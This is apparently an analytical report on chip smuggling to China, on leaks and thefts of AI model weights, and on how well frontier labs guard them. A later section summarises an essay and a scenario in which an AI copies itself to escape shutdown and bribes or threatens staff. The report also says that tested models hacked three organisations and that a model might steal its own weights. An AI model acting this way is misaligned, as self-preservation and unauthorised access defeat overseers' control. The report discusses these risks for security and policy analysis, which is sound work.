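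The government has since loosened some rules and tightened others. In January 2026 the department began considering licences for the more powerful H200 case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that this could allow exports of up to a million chips. On 16 November 2026 the government issued rules requiring a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil (McGuire, *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, 2026). The same rules stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of chips that they are not allowed to buy. Before that, a Chinese company could generally use chips in a Malaysian data centre legally over the internet. Epoch AI's estimate excludes such use.

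### Three related estimates

An early study, IAPS's *AI Chip Smuggling Into China*, found only limited smuggling but warned that it could grow. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, then extended CNAS's estimate to 2025. Epoch AI converted all three estimates into H100-equivalents, with 90% intervals in brackets.

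| Period | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | Uses the CNAS figure | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | No estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | No estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three intervals overlap a great deal, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch AI used part of the CNAS model, and all three rely on many of the same news reports. If the smugglers who talked to journalists exaggerated their sales, all three estimates are probably too high.

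Epoch AI's total is higher than ChinaTalk's mainly because it assumes that smugglers moved better chips. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, each equivalent to roughly two and a half H100s, while ChinaTalk assumed more H100s.

CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for export-controlled chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Different sellers could have been offering the same chips, or chips they didn't have.

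### How Epoch AI reaches its figure

Epoch AI began with a list of alleged smuggling cases from 2024 and 2025. The cases add up to 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two of them make up 89% of that total.

In the larger case, prosecutors accuse people associated with Supermicro, an American server maker, of arranging the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. Epoch AI converts this to 141,000 H100-equivalents. The other large case involves Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia later counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 chips, or 111,000 H100-equivalents, unaccounted for.

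Some of these chips may never have reached China, so Epoch AI counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers and between none and all of the missing Megaspeed chips. It then subtracts roughly another fifth because some reports could be false or overstated. Taking the middle of each range leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents.

Epoch AI then allows for smuggling that nobody has discovered. It assumes a median detection rate of about 25%, based partly on research into how often tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%) are detected. It argues that chip smuggling is easier to detect than drug smuggling because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier shipments. Dividing 150,000 by 25% gives 600,000. Epoch AI's simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from each range, gives a median of 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

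The table repeats the simple calculation with other detection rates.

| Detection rate | H100-equivalents if every allegation is true | After Epoch AI's discounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 600,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

The estimate depends far more on the assumed detection rate than on whether any one allegation is true. Leaving out Megaspeed would lower the estimate from 600,000 to about 430,000, whereas moving the detection rate from 10% to 80% changes it eightfold. Epoch AI gives the range for this rate as 10% to 80% in its main text and 10% to 60% in a note. The known total can also jump suddenly. It doubled when prosecutors unsealed the Supermicro indictment in March 2026.

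As a check, Epoch AI made a separate estimate based on sellers in China. Selling these chips is legal there, so dealers advertise. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Epoch AI assumed that there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, and that most of them handled between 204 and 12,000 chips a year.

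If 75 sellers each sold 1,600 chips a year, both figures near the middle of those ranges, they would sell 120,000 chips a year in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers, which would put all smuggling at about 146,000 chips a year. The full model also includes a few very large dealers. One company, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in about three months of 2025. With these dealers included, the model's estimate is 700,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

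The estimates based on exports and on sales in China are close, which is somewhat reassuring. But sales per dealer are uncertain across a sixtyfold range, so the agreement may be partly luck. Epoch AI averages the two estimates, giving more weight to the one based on exports, and gets 660,000. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is justified only if the two estimates have different errors. They share some sources, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

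The smuggled share of China's computing power is also uncertain, because it depends on an estimate of the total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* suggests that China has access to about an eighth of a world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, or 2.5 million. On that basis, 660,000 would be about a quarter of China's total rather than a third.

### What prosecutors have proved

The table shows five cases, including two that became public after Epoch AI's report. It leaves out some other large cases. In Singapore, for example, authorities arrested three people suspected of diverting servers worth $390 million, according to CNAS.

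| Case | Goods involved | Alleged to have reached China | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers, 2024–25 | $2.5 billion of servers | At least $510 million | One guilty plea, one not-guilty plea, one defendant at large |
| Megaspeed, 2023–25 | At least 136,000 chips | Up to 50,000 chips | Under investigation, denies wrongdoing |
| Greg Lui, 2023–24 | Over $300 million of servers | Over $300 million | Indicted |
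| Hao Global, 2024–25 | About $160 million of chips | About $50 million | Company and owner pleaded guilty |
| Taiwanese case | 130 servers | 74 servers | Nine people indicted |

The Supermicro figures come from the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. The $510 million covers only a few weeks in April and May 2025, so the total could be much higher. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer", pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro.

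Alan Hsu, who owns the Texas company Hao Global, admitted to exporting or trying to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. The local news site Covering Katy reports that prosecutors think about $50 million of them got through. Epoch AI counts this as 1,776 chips, less than 1% of the chips in its list of alleged cases. Most of that list is still untested in court.

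About 31% of the hardware by value got through in the Hao Global case, as did 57% of the servers in the Taiwanese case. These shares can't be treated as a general success rate for smugglers, because investigators broke up both schemes, and schemes they never found probably got a larger share through. Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have tried to move in total, so there is no reliable failure rate per attempt.

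### How the checks failed

Exporters ask their customers who will use the chips, and customers can lie. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors say the defendants and their buyer forged records naming a company in Southeast Asia as the end user. In a Florida case, the supposed buyer was Janford Realtor, which had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

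Nvidia's screening of Megaspeed also looks weak. In November 2023 Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, four days after its ownership moved to a new Singaporean company. McGuire, citing the New York Times, writes that it had no customers, no experience running data centres and very little money. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed reportedly kept getting chips from other Nvidia customers.

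In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance staff visited the warehouse where its customer was supposedly keeping the servers and counted 2,107. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. Asking the customer to switch them on would presumably have shown that they didn't work.

Some of the replicas reappeared when the Commerce Department inspected in December 2025. A surveillance camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers, according to the indictment. The same fakes were meant to fool both the company's audit and the government's inspection, so the two checks are much less independent than they seem. Still, the inspection may not have failed, since the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to this buyer well before the charges became public, and prosecutors charged Sun three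 months after the visit.

Customs officers were unlikely to stop goods that went first to a country that required no licence. In a Los Angeles case, the paperwork for shipments to Malaysia and Singapore looked valid when the goods left the United States. In another case, prosecutors say that workers in an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake brand, "SANDKYAN", and that the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Investigators still seized more than $50 million of chips in the operation that caught Hsu, so enforcement at this stage stopped some of the smuggling.

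All these checks depended on documents, labels or displays that a smuggler could fake. In the Supermicro case, the alleged organisers included a board member and the head of the company's Taiwan office, who were well placed to know what the auditors would look for. The government had few people to make closer checks. CNAS estimated that smugglers made about $140 million from three reported cases, while the government's annual budget for export enforcement was $55 million.

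### Evidence from later in 2026

On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had long denied this. He didn't say how many chips had gone to China or to Megaspeed. His testimony makes an estimate near zero untenable, but it is no reason to change Epoch AI's median.

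In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang wrote that he doesn't believe Nvidia sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them. He also said no company could stop smuggling alone. Nvidia now has a tool, Fleet Intelligence, meant to help detect smuggled chips. If it works, it could provide a count of chips after sale, which all these estimates lack.

Public documents show only small quantities. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.5% of the alleged Supermicro purchases. C4ADS also found Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026 in which universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million.

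C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* says such purchases are hard to spot because buyers often include the chips in large orders for many products, and the sellers are often regional dealers with no licence from Nvidia. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the trade. However, the contracts can't show when each chip entered China, and some of the chips could have been imported legally. For example, a state institute bought four A100s, which were legal to import until October 2022, and ChinaTalk estimates that China bought about 198,000 A100s before then.

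Trade statistics suggest smuggling on a much larger scale. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power that Epoch AI uses for the Supermicro servers, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries can record the same trade differently for innocent reasons, and not every server holds AI chips. The gap may also include servers from the known cases, so it shouldn't be added to them. It is useful mainly as evidence that many diverted servers reached China.

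Two recent estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's or higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, that is the power draw of about a million H100s, though some of the chips may have arrived in 2026. *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together provide almost half of China's AI computing power.

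The case against Greg Lui shows that Epoch AI was right to allow for undiscovered smuggling. CNA's *US arrests man over alleged smuggling* (2026) dates his alleged shipments to 2023 and 2024, but the charges became public only in October 2026, and he isn't on Epoch AI's list. At $25,000 per H100, $300 million would buy about 12,000 chips, a small part of the several hundred thousand that would still be undiscovered if the 25% detection rate is right.

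The November rules require licences for the countries through which most of these shipments passed, but they leave at least one gap. McGuire notes that American rules don't prohibit selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026) identified two Californian customers with Chinese owners.

### What the controls achieved

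Smuggling on this scale doesn't mean that the controls failed. Epoch AI's figure of 660,000 is about 3% of the world's stock, roughly as much as one American developer, xAI, had at the time. Smuggled chips also cost perhaps one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so Chinese developers get fewer chips for their money. One dealer reportedly sold servers worth about $50 million for $103 million.

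If IFP is right that the 2026 licensing rule could allow legal exports of a million H200s, the rule could bring more computing power into China than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote in an older article that, under the early controls, China could still get useful quantities of H100s but far fewer than it wanted, and that the rules had slowed its progress.

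Critics can reply that smuggled chips' share of China's computing power matters more than their share of the world's. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's computing power, they have offset much of the controls' effect. Some also argued that the Chinese developer DeepSeek showed the controls were ineffective, because it trained its V3 model with only about 2.8 million hours of chip time. In testimony to Congress, Gregory Allen said this argument had some merit but rejected the further claim that developers no longer need huge numbers of advanced chips. The controls seem to have made Chinese AI development slower and more expensive, though nobody can say exactly how much.

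That is a partial success because a developer with half as many chips has to train a smaller model or take longer. Smugglers also have to repeat the crime for every new batch, and each shipment is another chance for someone to notice. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023 and grew until it was moving hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers in a few weeks.

A thief needs to copy a weight file only once. Suppose a smuggler or thief makes ten independent attempts, and a control has a 90% chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are equal shipments of chips, on average a tenth of the chips get through. If they are attempts to copy the weights, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, and one success gives the thief the whole model. To reduce that chance to 5%, the control would have to stop about 99.5% of attempts. Raising the price of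 obtaining a copy doesn't help much either, since the thief pays it only once.

Chip controls could limit how widely a thief uses a stolen model, because each running copy needs hardware, but they would have to be much tighter than they have been. A model the size of Kimi K3 fills the memory of about 20 H100s, so even 290,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of Epoch AI's range, could run thousands of copies at once.

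## What has been stolen or leaked from AI developers so far?

As of early December 2026, no leading developer had reported the theft of its best model's weights, and there was no public case of anyone running a stolen frontier model. But developers have lost weights they guarded less closely, an employee has stolen trade secrets, and outsiders have used at least one restricted model without permission.

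| Case | What got out | Who took it or let it out | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, October 2022 | Weights and source code of an image model | Unknown intruder | Files posted online |
| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Weights of four language models | Unknown, probably someone with approved access | Files posted online |
| Mistral, January 2024 | Compressed weights of an older model | Employee of a customer | Files posted online |
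| Meta's Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Weights due for release the next day | Unknown | Files posted online |
| Google, 2022–23 | Over 1,000 files on AI chips and software | Software engineer | Indictment |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of its technology | Unknown intruder | Newspaper report |
| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files (alleged) | Departing engineer | Lawsuit |
| Anthropic's Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model but not its weights | Small group including a contractor's worker | News report |

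### Weights that leaked

NovelAI, an American company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, launched an image model on 3 October 2022. Three days later an intruder got into its code repositories, and the model's weights and source code soon appeared on file-sharing networks. NovelAI had built the model by further training Stable Diffusion, a published image model, so many hobbyists already had software that could run it on a home computer. They merged the stolen weights into their own models and shared the results. Even if NovelAI had removed every exact copy, the merged models would have remained.

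Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models in four sizes, on 24 February 2023, and gave the weights to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to the files on the message board 4chan. The download was about 220 gigabytes, a seventh the size of Kimi K3. Meta got some websites to remove copies, but people could still get the files from one another. Within another week a programmer had published software that ran the smallest version on a laptop. That July Meta released the next generation for almost anyone to download, which ended any attempt to contain that line of models.

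The Mistral leak began when someone anonymously uploaded a model to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model that Mistral, a French developer, sold access to over the internet. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an old model. He suggested that the uploader credit Mistral but didn't demand the file's removal.

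The Llama 3.1 leak did Meta little harm, since the company published the model a day later. But it showed that size alone doesn't stop a leaked file from spreading. Hobbyists shared the largest version even though it was about 820 gigabytes, more than half the size of Kimi K3.

These leaks are poor evidence of how hard it is to steal weights from a closely guarded system, because Mistral had given its model to customers and Meta had given LLaMA to outside researchers. Leading developers now guard their best models much more closely, though they don't always keep them on their own hardware. Anthropic, for example, also sells access to Claude through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

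The public learned of all four leaks because someone posted the files. A thief who wanted to use a model privately, or sell it to one buyer, would not have done that, so the known leaks of weights are nearly all cases in which someone made them public.

### Trade secrets

The strongest case of theft from a leading developer involves Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Starting in May 2022, he moved more than a thousand confidential files to a personal account. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together, but did not include model weights. During the same period, he took a senior role at one Chinese technology company and founded another. On 29 January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

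Google's own monitoring eventually helped to catch Ding. In December 2023, about 19 months after he began copying files, the company noticed that he had uploaded more while he was in China, and a search of his network activity then revealed the earlier copying. Google did better than the NSA and the CIA, where no internal alarm revealed any of the large thefts, but 19 months would be far too late for weights. Ding also fits the pattern among American spies, most of whom seem to have decided to steal only after they were hired.

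The case against Xuechen Li, a former engineer at Elon Musk's AI company xAI, is weaker because it rests on allegations in a civil suit. In August 2025 xAI accused him of copying confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A judge temporarily barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI. xAI also sued OpenAI, but in February 2026 the same judge dismissed that complaint because it failed to show misconduct by OpenAI, while allowing xAI to amend it.

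Outsiders have stolen secrets too. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took private information about its technology. *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the incident among the industry's security lapses. The New York Times broke the story in July 2024 and reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives had told staff and the board in April 2023, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

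Suppliers also hold valuable material. Hackers stole and auctioned private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the newsletter *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*. An AI developer can't fix a supplier's weaknesses by improving its own network, just as the NSA's reforms could not stop an executive at Trenchant.

Developers can also leak secrets by accident. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, in a routine software update, and blamed human error. The release included no weights. A count of AI thefts would leave out such mistakes, just as a count of escapes from English prisons leaves out the far larger number of prisoners released by mistake.

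### Reaching a model without taking it

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a few large companies access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities. It withheld the model from everyone else because it feared hackers would use it. Miller (2026), in *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, describes how a small group of unauthorised users gained access anyway. Bloomberg, which first reported the access, said that they reached the model through a contractor's systems and that one of them worked for a contractor. They had been using it for about two weeks when Bloomberg reported it. Anthropic said it had no evidence that they had gone beyond the contractor's systems.

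These people could use the model but never had the file, so Anthropic could still examine their requests and cut them off. Even a few uses could still do lasting harm if the model found a serious vulnerability and the user exploited it. The case also shows that a short access list can leave many people able to let someone in. Anthropic had limited the model to a small number of organisations, but each had its own employees and contractors.

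In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with help from Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) reports that they did so as part of a bug-hunting programme, so this was a test and not a theft. Breaking into a company is also much less than copying its weights, which should be protected by further controls. But OpenAI's outer defences did not stop three people with a commercial AI model, who are a much weaker opponent than an intelligence service.

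Models under test at OpenAI and Anthropic also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers in 2026, as Chan reported in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026).

### How secure are OpenAI and Anthropic now?

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the middle of RAND's five security levels. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Reuters could not independently verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

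Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the reviews, saying that RAND did them without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This objection is reasonable because an outsider can miss controls that a company keeps secret. But an outsider can also miss that some controls exist only on paper, as some of the NSA's post-Snowden reforms did, so a review with full access could have produced a higher or lower rating.

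What Anthropic has published about itself points to much the same level. The February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) sets out the protection it gives its more capable models, which it calls ASL-3. The aim is to stop most attackers from stealing the weights. Anthropic explicitly leaves three groups out of that aim:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources, which can develop attacks using previously unknown software flaws
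- "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access

RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders. Anthropic's stated aim excludes the insiders with the best access, so it appears to fall slightly short of SL3, which matches the reported rating. It is also unclear how many people that exclusion covers. If it covers cloud-company staff who can reach the machines that run Claude, the group includes many people outside Anthropic.

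The same report lists ten controls. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave sensitive systems, requires a second employee to approve requests for access to weights, and blocks staff from saving weights to storage outside its control. It also collects activity logs in one place and uses software to look for anomalies. Similar controls were missing when Snowden copied his documents and when someone copied the CIA's hacking tools. If Anthropic's controls work as described, a similar theft there would be much harder. But Anthropic doesn't give the transfer limit or any test results for these controls, so an outsider can't tell how much harder.

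Six months later the company had not closed the gap. According to Faisal, Anthropic wrote in the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, or for anything stronger. Sophisticated insiders and states using new kinds of attack were still out of scope. Anthropic added that no frontier developer met the standard and that it was investing heavily to meet it. This admission is more convincing than an anonymous leak because a company has little reason to understate its own security.

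Security has probably improved somewhat since 2024. In June of that year, the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which had met insiders from several leading developers, described security so poor that The Washington Times (2024) called it "pitiful". But Gladstone and RAND used different methods, so comparing their judgments doesn't reveal how much has changed.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclose

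OpenAI says less in public about how it protects weights. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for managing dangerous capabilities, lists types of security control for highly capable models, including layered defences, restricted access and independent audits, but does not tie them to RAND's levels. In July 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had started keeping some of its technology on offline computers and blocking outgoing connections unless staff had approved them. These are sensible measures against bulk copying, but a newspaper's description of them is not enough to rate OpenAI's security.

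Google DeepMind does use RAND's scale. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it recommends roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for a model that greatly speeds up AI research, and SL4 for one that could fully automate that research. Google recommends these levels for the whole industry, arguing that one company's security achieves little if its rivals lose similar models. The recommendations don't show what level Google's own systems have reached, and neither do the reviews in the Financial Times report, which covered only OpenAI and Anthropic.

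All three companies face attackers whom SL3 is not designed to stop. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the head of Strider, a firm that sells intelligence on such threats, as saying that spies target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Strider has a commercial interest in saying so, but the developers seem to share its concern, since they are recruiting former intelligence staff. American officials also suspect hackers linked to China of getting into sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). If they did, they could probably also get into a company that says it isn't ready for them.

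### Why no known theft is weak evidence

A theft of weights becomes public only if someone notices it and someone reveals it, and neither is likely when the thief is a state.

A developer may not notice that its model has been stolen. Harold Martin and Peter Williams both went undetected for longer than today's most valuable models have existed. Someone who stole a leading model in 2025 and kept quiet could easily still be undiscovered, even if investigators will eventually find out. Well-run companies also overlook failures in their own safeguards. Anthropic disclosed in August that it had missed a gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for misuse, for eleven months, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). These classifiers don't detect theft, but theft alarms can also fail without anyone noticing.

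A developer that does notice may keep the theft to itself, as OpenAI did with the 2023 intrusion for more than a year. The law doesn't guarantee publicity either. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report stolen weights to the state only if the theft leads to death or injury, and it exempts the reports from public-records requests. The European Union's stricter code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, requires developers to tell the EU's AI Office about stolen weights within days, but the public may still not hear about the theft. An intelligence agency that discovers a theft by spying on the thief also has reasons to keep it secret.

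There are reasons to expect some thefts to surface. Large transfers are easier to spot, and a thief who sold access to the model would risk exposure because users might recognise it from its answers, as they did with Mistral's model within days. That risk wouldn't deter an intelligence service that ran the model only on its own computers. A company that used a stolen model to improve its own might look like one that had copied the model's behaviour through its public interface, which requires no break-in.

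So the silence should change an estimate only a little. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that some state has already stolen a leading model, and a one-in-five chance that the public would have heard about such a theft by now. Hearing nothing lowers the 30% to about 26%. If the chance of hearing were four in five, the 30% would fall to about 8%. The 30% is only an example, but the Martin, Williams and OpenAI cases all suggest that one in five is closer to the truth than four in five for a thief who stays quiet.

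## Which of these records is the best guide to weights?

With no known theft of a leading model to count, an estimate has to start from some other record. Prisons are a tempting choice, and the argument from them runs as follows:

1. A high-security prison controls the people inside it almost completely. Staff decide where prisoners sleep, when they move and whom they meet, and can search them at any time.
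2. Drugs and phones still reach prisoners every year.
3. AI developers control their employees and buildings far less than that.
4. So the weights of their models will leak.

The evidence for the first three statements is good. On the third, Faisal reports that Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks developers spend too little on security given what they say about their models' risks.

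The conclusion doesn't follow, because the amount of control isn't the only thing that determines how often things get past it. Prisons find drugs about 1,900 times as often as a prisoner escapes, though they have the same staff and legal powers to prevent both. The rate also depends on how many people try, how easy the thing is to spot and how many exits there are. A developer can also record every file that leaves its servers, which is a kind of control no prison has.

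The prison record still supports a weaker conclusion, that strict control doesn't guarantee containment. Even near-total power over people doesn't stop smuggling when many people want the goods and can keep trying. But we can't use this to estimate how often containment would fail.

### The AI as an inmate

In *The El Chapo model of AI containment*, Chris Said (2023) makes a related argument in which the AI itself is the prisoner. Newcomers sometimes ask how software trapped inside a computer could do much damage, and Said answers with examples of crime bosses who kept working from prison. Lucky Luciano controlled New York's harbour from a cell, and Vincent Basciano ordered murders. Joaquín Guzmán, known as El Chapo, ran Mexico's Sinaloa cartel through intermediaries and bribed nearly everyone in his prison so that he could escape.

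Said then borrows a scenario from the writer Holden Karnofsky. Companies earn more as they hand more decisions to AI systems, and some let AI run their physical security too. One system, trained to raise the share price, secretly contacts AIs at other companies and tries to copy itself so that nobody can shut it down. It needs human help, so it bribes or threatens an employee, then uses its first recruits to gain others. Said thinks El Chapo's career makes this scenario easier to believe, but doesn't claim to know how likely it is.

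The essay then compares El Chapo's security with that of AI models. El Chapo was one man who could speak to only a few people outside and couldn't go online. AI models have read almost the entire internet, anyone online can start a conversation with one, and anyone can copy and modify a model whose developer has published the weights. Said therefore asks why a powerful AI that might have harmful goals should ever run under weaker security than that Mexican prison, or than the Colorado supermax that holds El Chapo now. Said asks for reasons to be confident that weaker security will be enough, and doubts that anyone can give them.

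The crime bosses prove that a confined person can cause great harm outside, but they don't show how often it happens, because Said chose three who succeeded and didn't count those who failed. Guzmán's history suggests that stricter security helps. He escaped from two Mexican maximum-security prisons, in 2001 and 2015, but hasn't escaped from the supermax since he arrived in 2019. The supermax cuts its prisoners off from almost everyone, which a developer can't do to a model it sells access to. It could do so to a model it hasn't released, and Said's challenge is hardest to answer for those models.

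Some of the essay's worries have grown more pressing. It warned about the trend towards publishing weights, and China has since embraced open-weight models, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (2026). Claude's break-ins during testing are another example. In three of them, a misconfigured test environment had given the models internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

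But Said is writing about an AI that manipulates people, which a stored file can't do. The dangers of manipulation and theft overlap when a model steals its own weights, a possibility Banerjee lists in *Why Steal Model Weights*. The supermax is a useful standard to aim for in preventing theft by people, but the crime boss cases don't show how often such thefts succeed.

### Comparing the records

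The table compares weights with the four records on features that affect how often a theft succeeds or how much harm it does.

| Feature | Contraband | Escapes | Copied secrets | Smuggled chips | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | In | Out | Out | Across a border | Out |
| Number of items | Many thousands a year | One prisoner | Up to about 1.5 million files | Hundreds of thousands | One model, in many identical copies |
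| Size | Fits in a pocket | A human body | Fits on a drive | Heavy servers | Fits on a drive |
| Does the original stay? | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| People with access | Hundreds of staff and visitors | The staff around one prisoner | From a small team to 500,000 | Anyone who handles them after sale | Hundreds per developer in 2024 |
| Attacker's resources | Dealers, organised crime | One prisoner, perhaps with friends outside | Usually one employee, sometimes a state | Companies with hundreds of millions of dollars | From one employee to a state with $1 billion |
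| When does anyone notice? | Often never | Usually within hours | After about a year, or much later if the thief keeps quiet | After months or years, if ever | Unknown, probably late |
| Is one success enough? | No | Yes | Often | No | Yes |

Contraband is the poorest match because drug tests measure a steady flow of small items to many buyers, not the chance of a theft. A positive rate of 30% in a prison of 500 men means that about 150 had recently taken drugs. One dealer might have supplied all of them from a few parcels after losing ten others at the wall. A 30% yearly risk of theft would instead mean that about three in ten similar developers lost a model each year.

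The direction of movement also matters. Prisons have to let things in every day, but a developer rarely needs to send a whole weight file anywhere except between its own data centres, so it can treat any other large transfer as suspicious. But the ways prison controls fail do carry over to weights. Suppliers change routes, employees help them, and equipment stays broken. A thief who finds the USB ports blocked may likewise look for a backup server.

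Escapes are a closer match in one respect, because the guards know what they are guarding and one failure is enough to lose it. Prisons full of drugs still hold nearly all their prisoners, which is encouraging, but that success depends on counting them. If a prisoner could leave a perfect double in his cell, every head count would be right, nobody would start a search, and the official number of escapes would stay at zero. A developer that checks only whether its weights are still in place would likewise not notice if a copy got out.

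The record of secrets copied in bulk is the best guide to weights. The original stays where it was, the thief often has legitimate access, a foreign state may want the material, and the owner usually finds out late and from someone else. This record also gives failures per organisation, which is the unit a developer needs.

Of the remaining differences between weights and secret documents, two make weights easier to protect and the rest make them harder. Intelligence analysts have to read documents to do their jobs, but almost everyone who needs a model can use it without reading its weights. A thief who takes a tenth of an archive has thousands of useful documents, while a tenth of a weight file is nearly worthless by itself.

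On the other hand, the NSA and the CIA vet all their staff and keep their secrets on closed networks. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that AI companies serve the public, often from rented chips in shared data centres in many places. The same weights stay there unchanged through millions of requests. Even if a government keeps one copy on a well-guarded classified network, a thief can target a copy somewhere else.

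Smuggled chips are mainly useful as evidence of what buyers can pay. Chinese buyers have obtained hundreds of thousands of them, often paying well above list price, and buyers with that much money could also bribe an employee or hire hackers.

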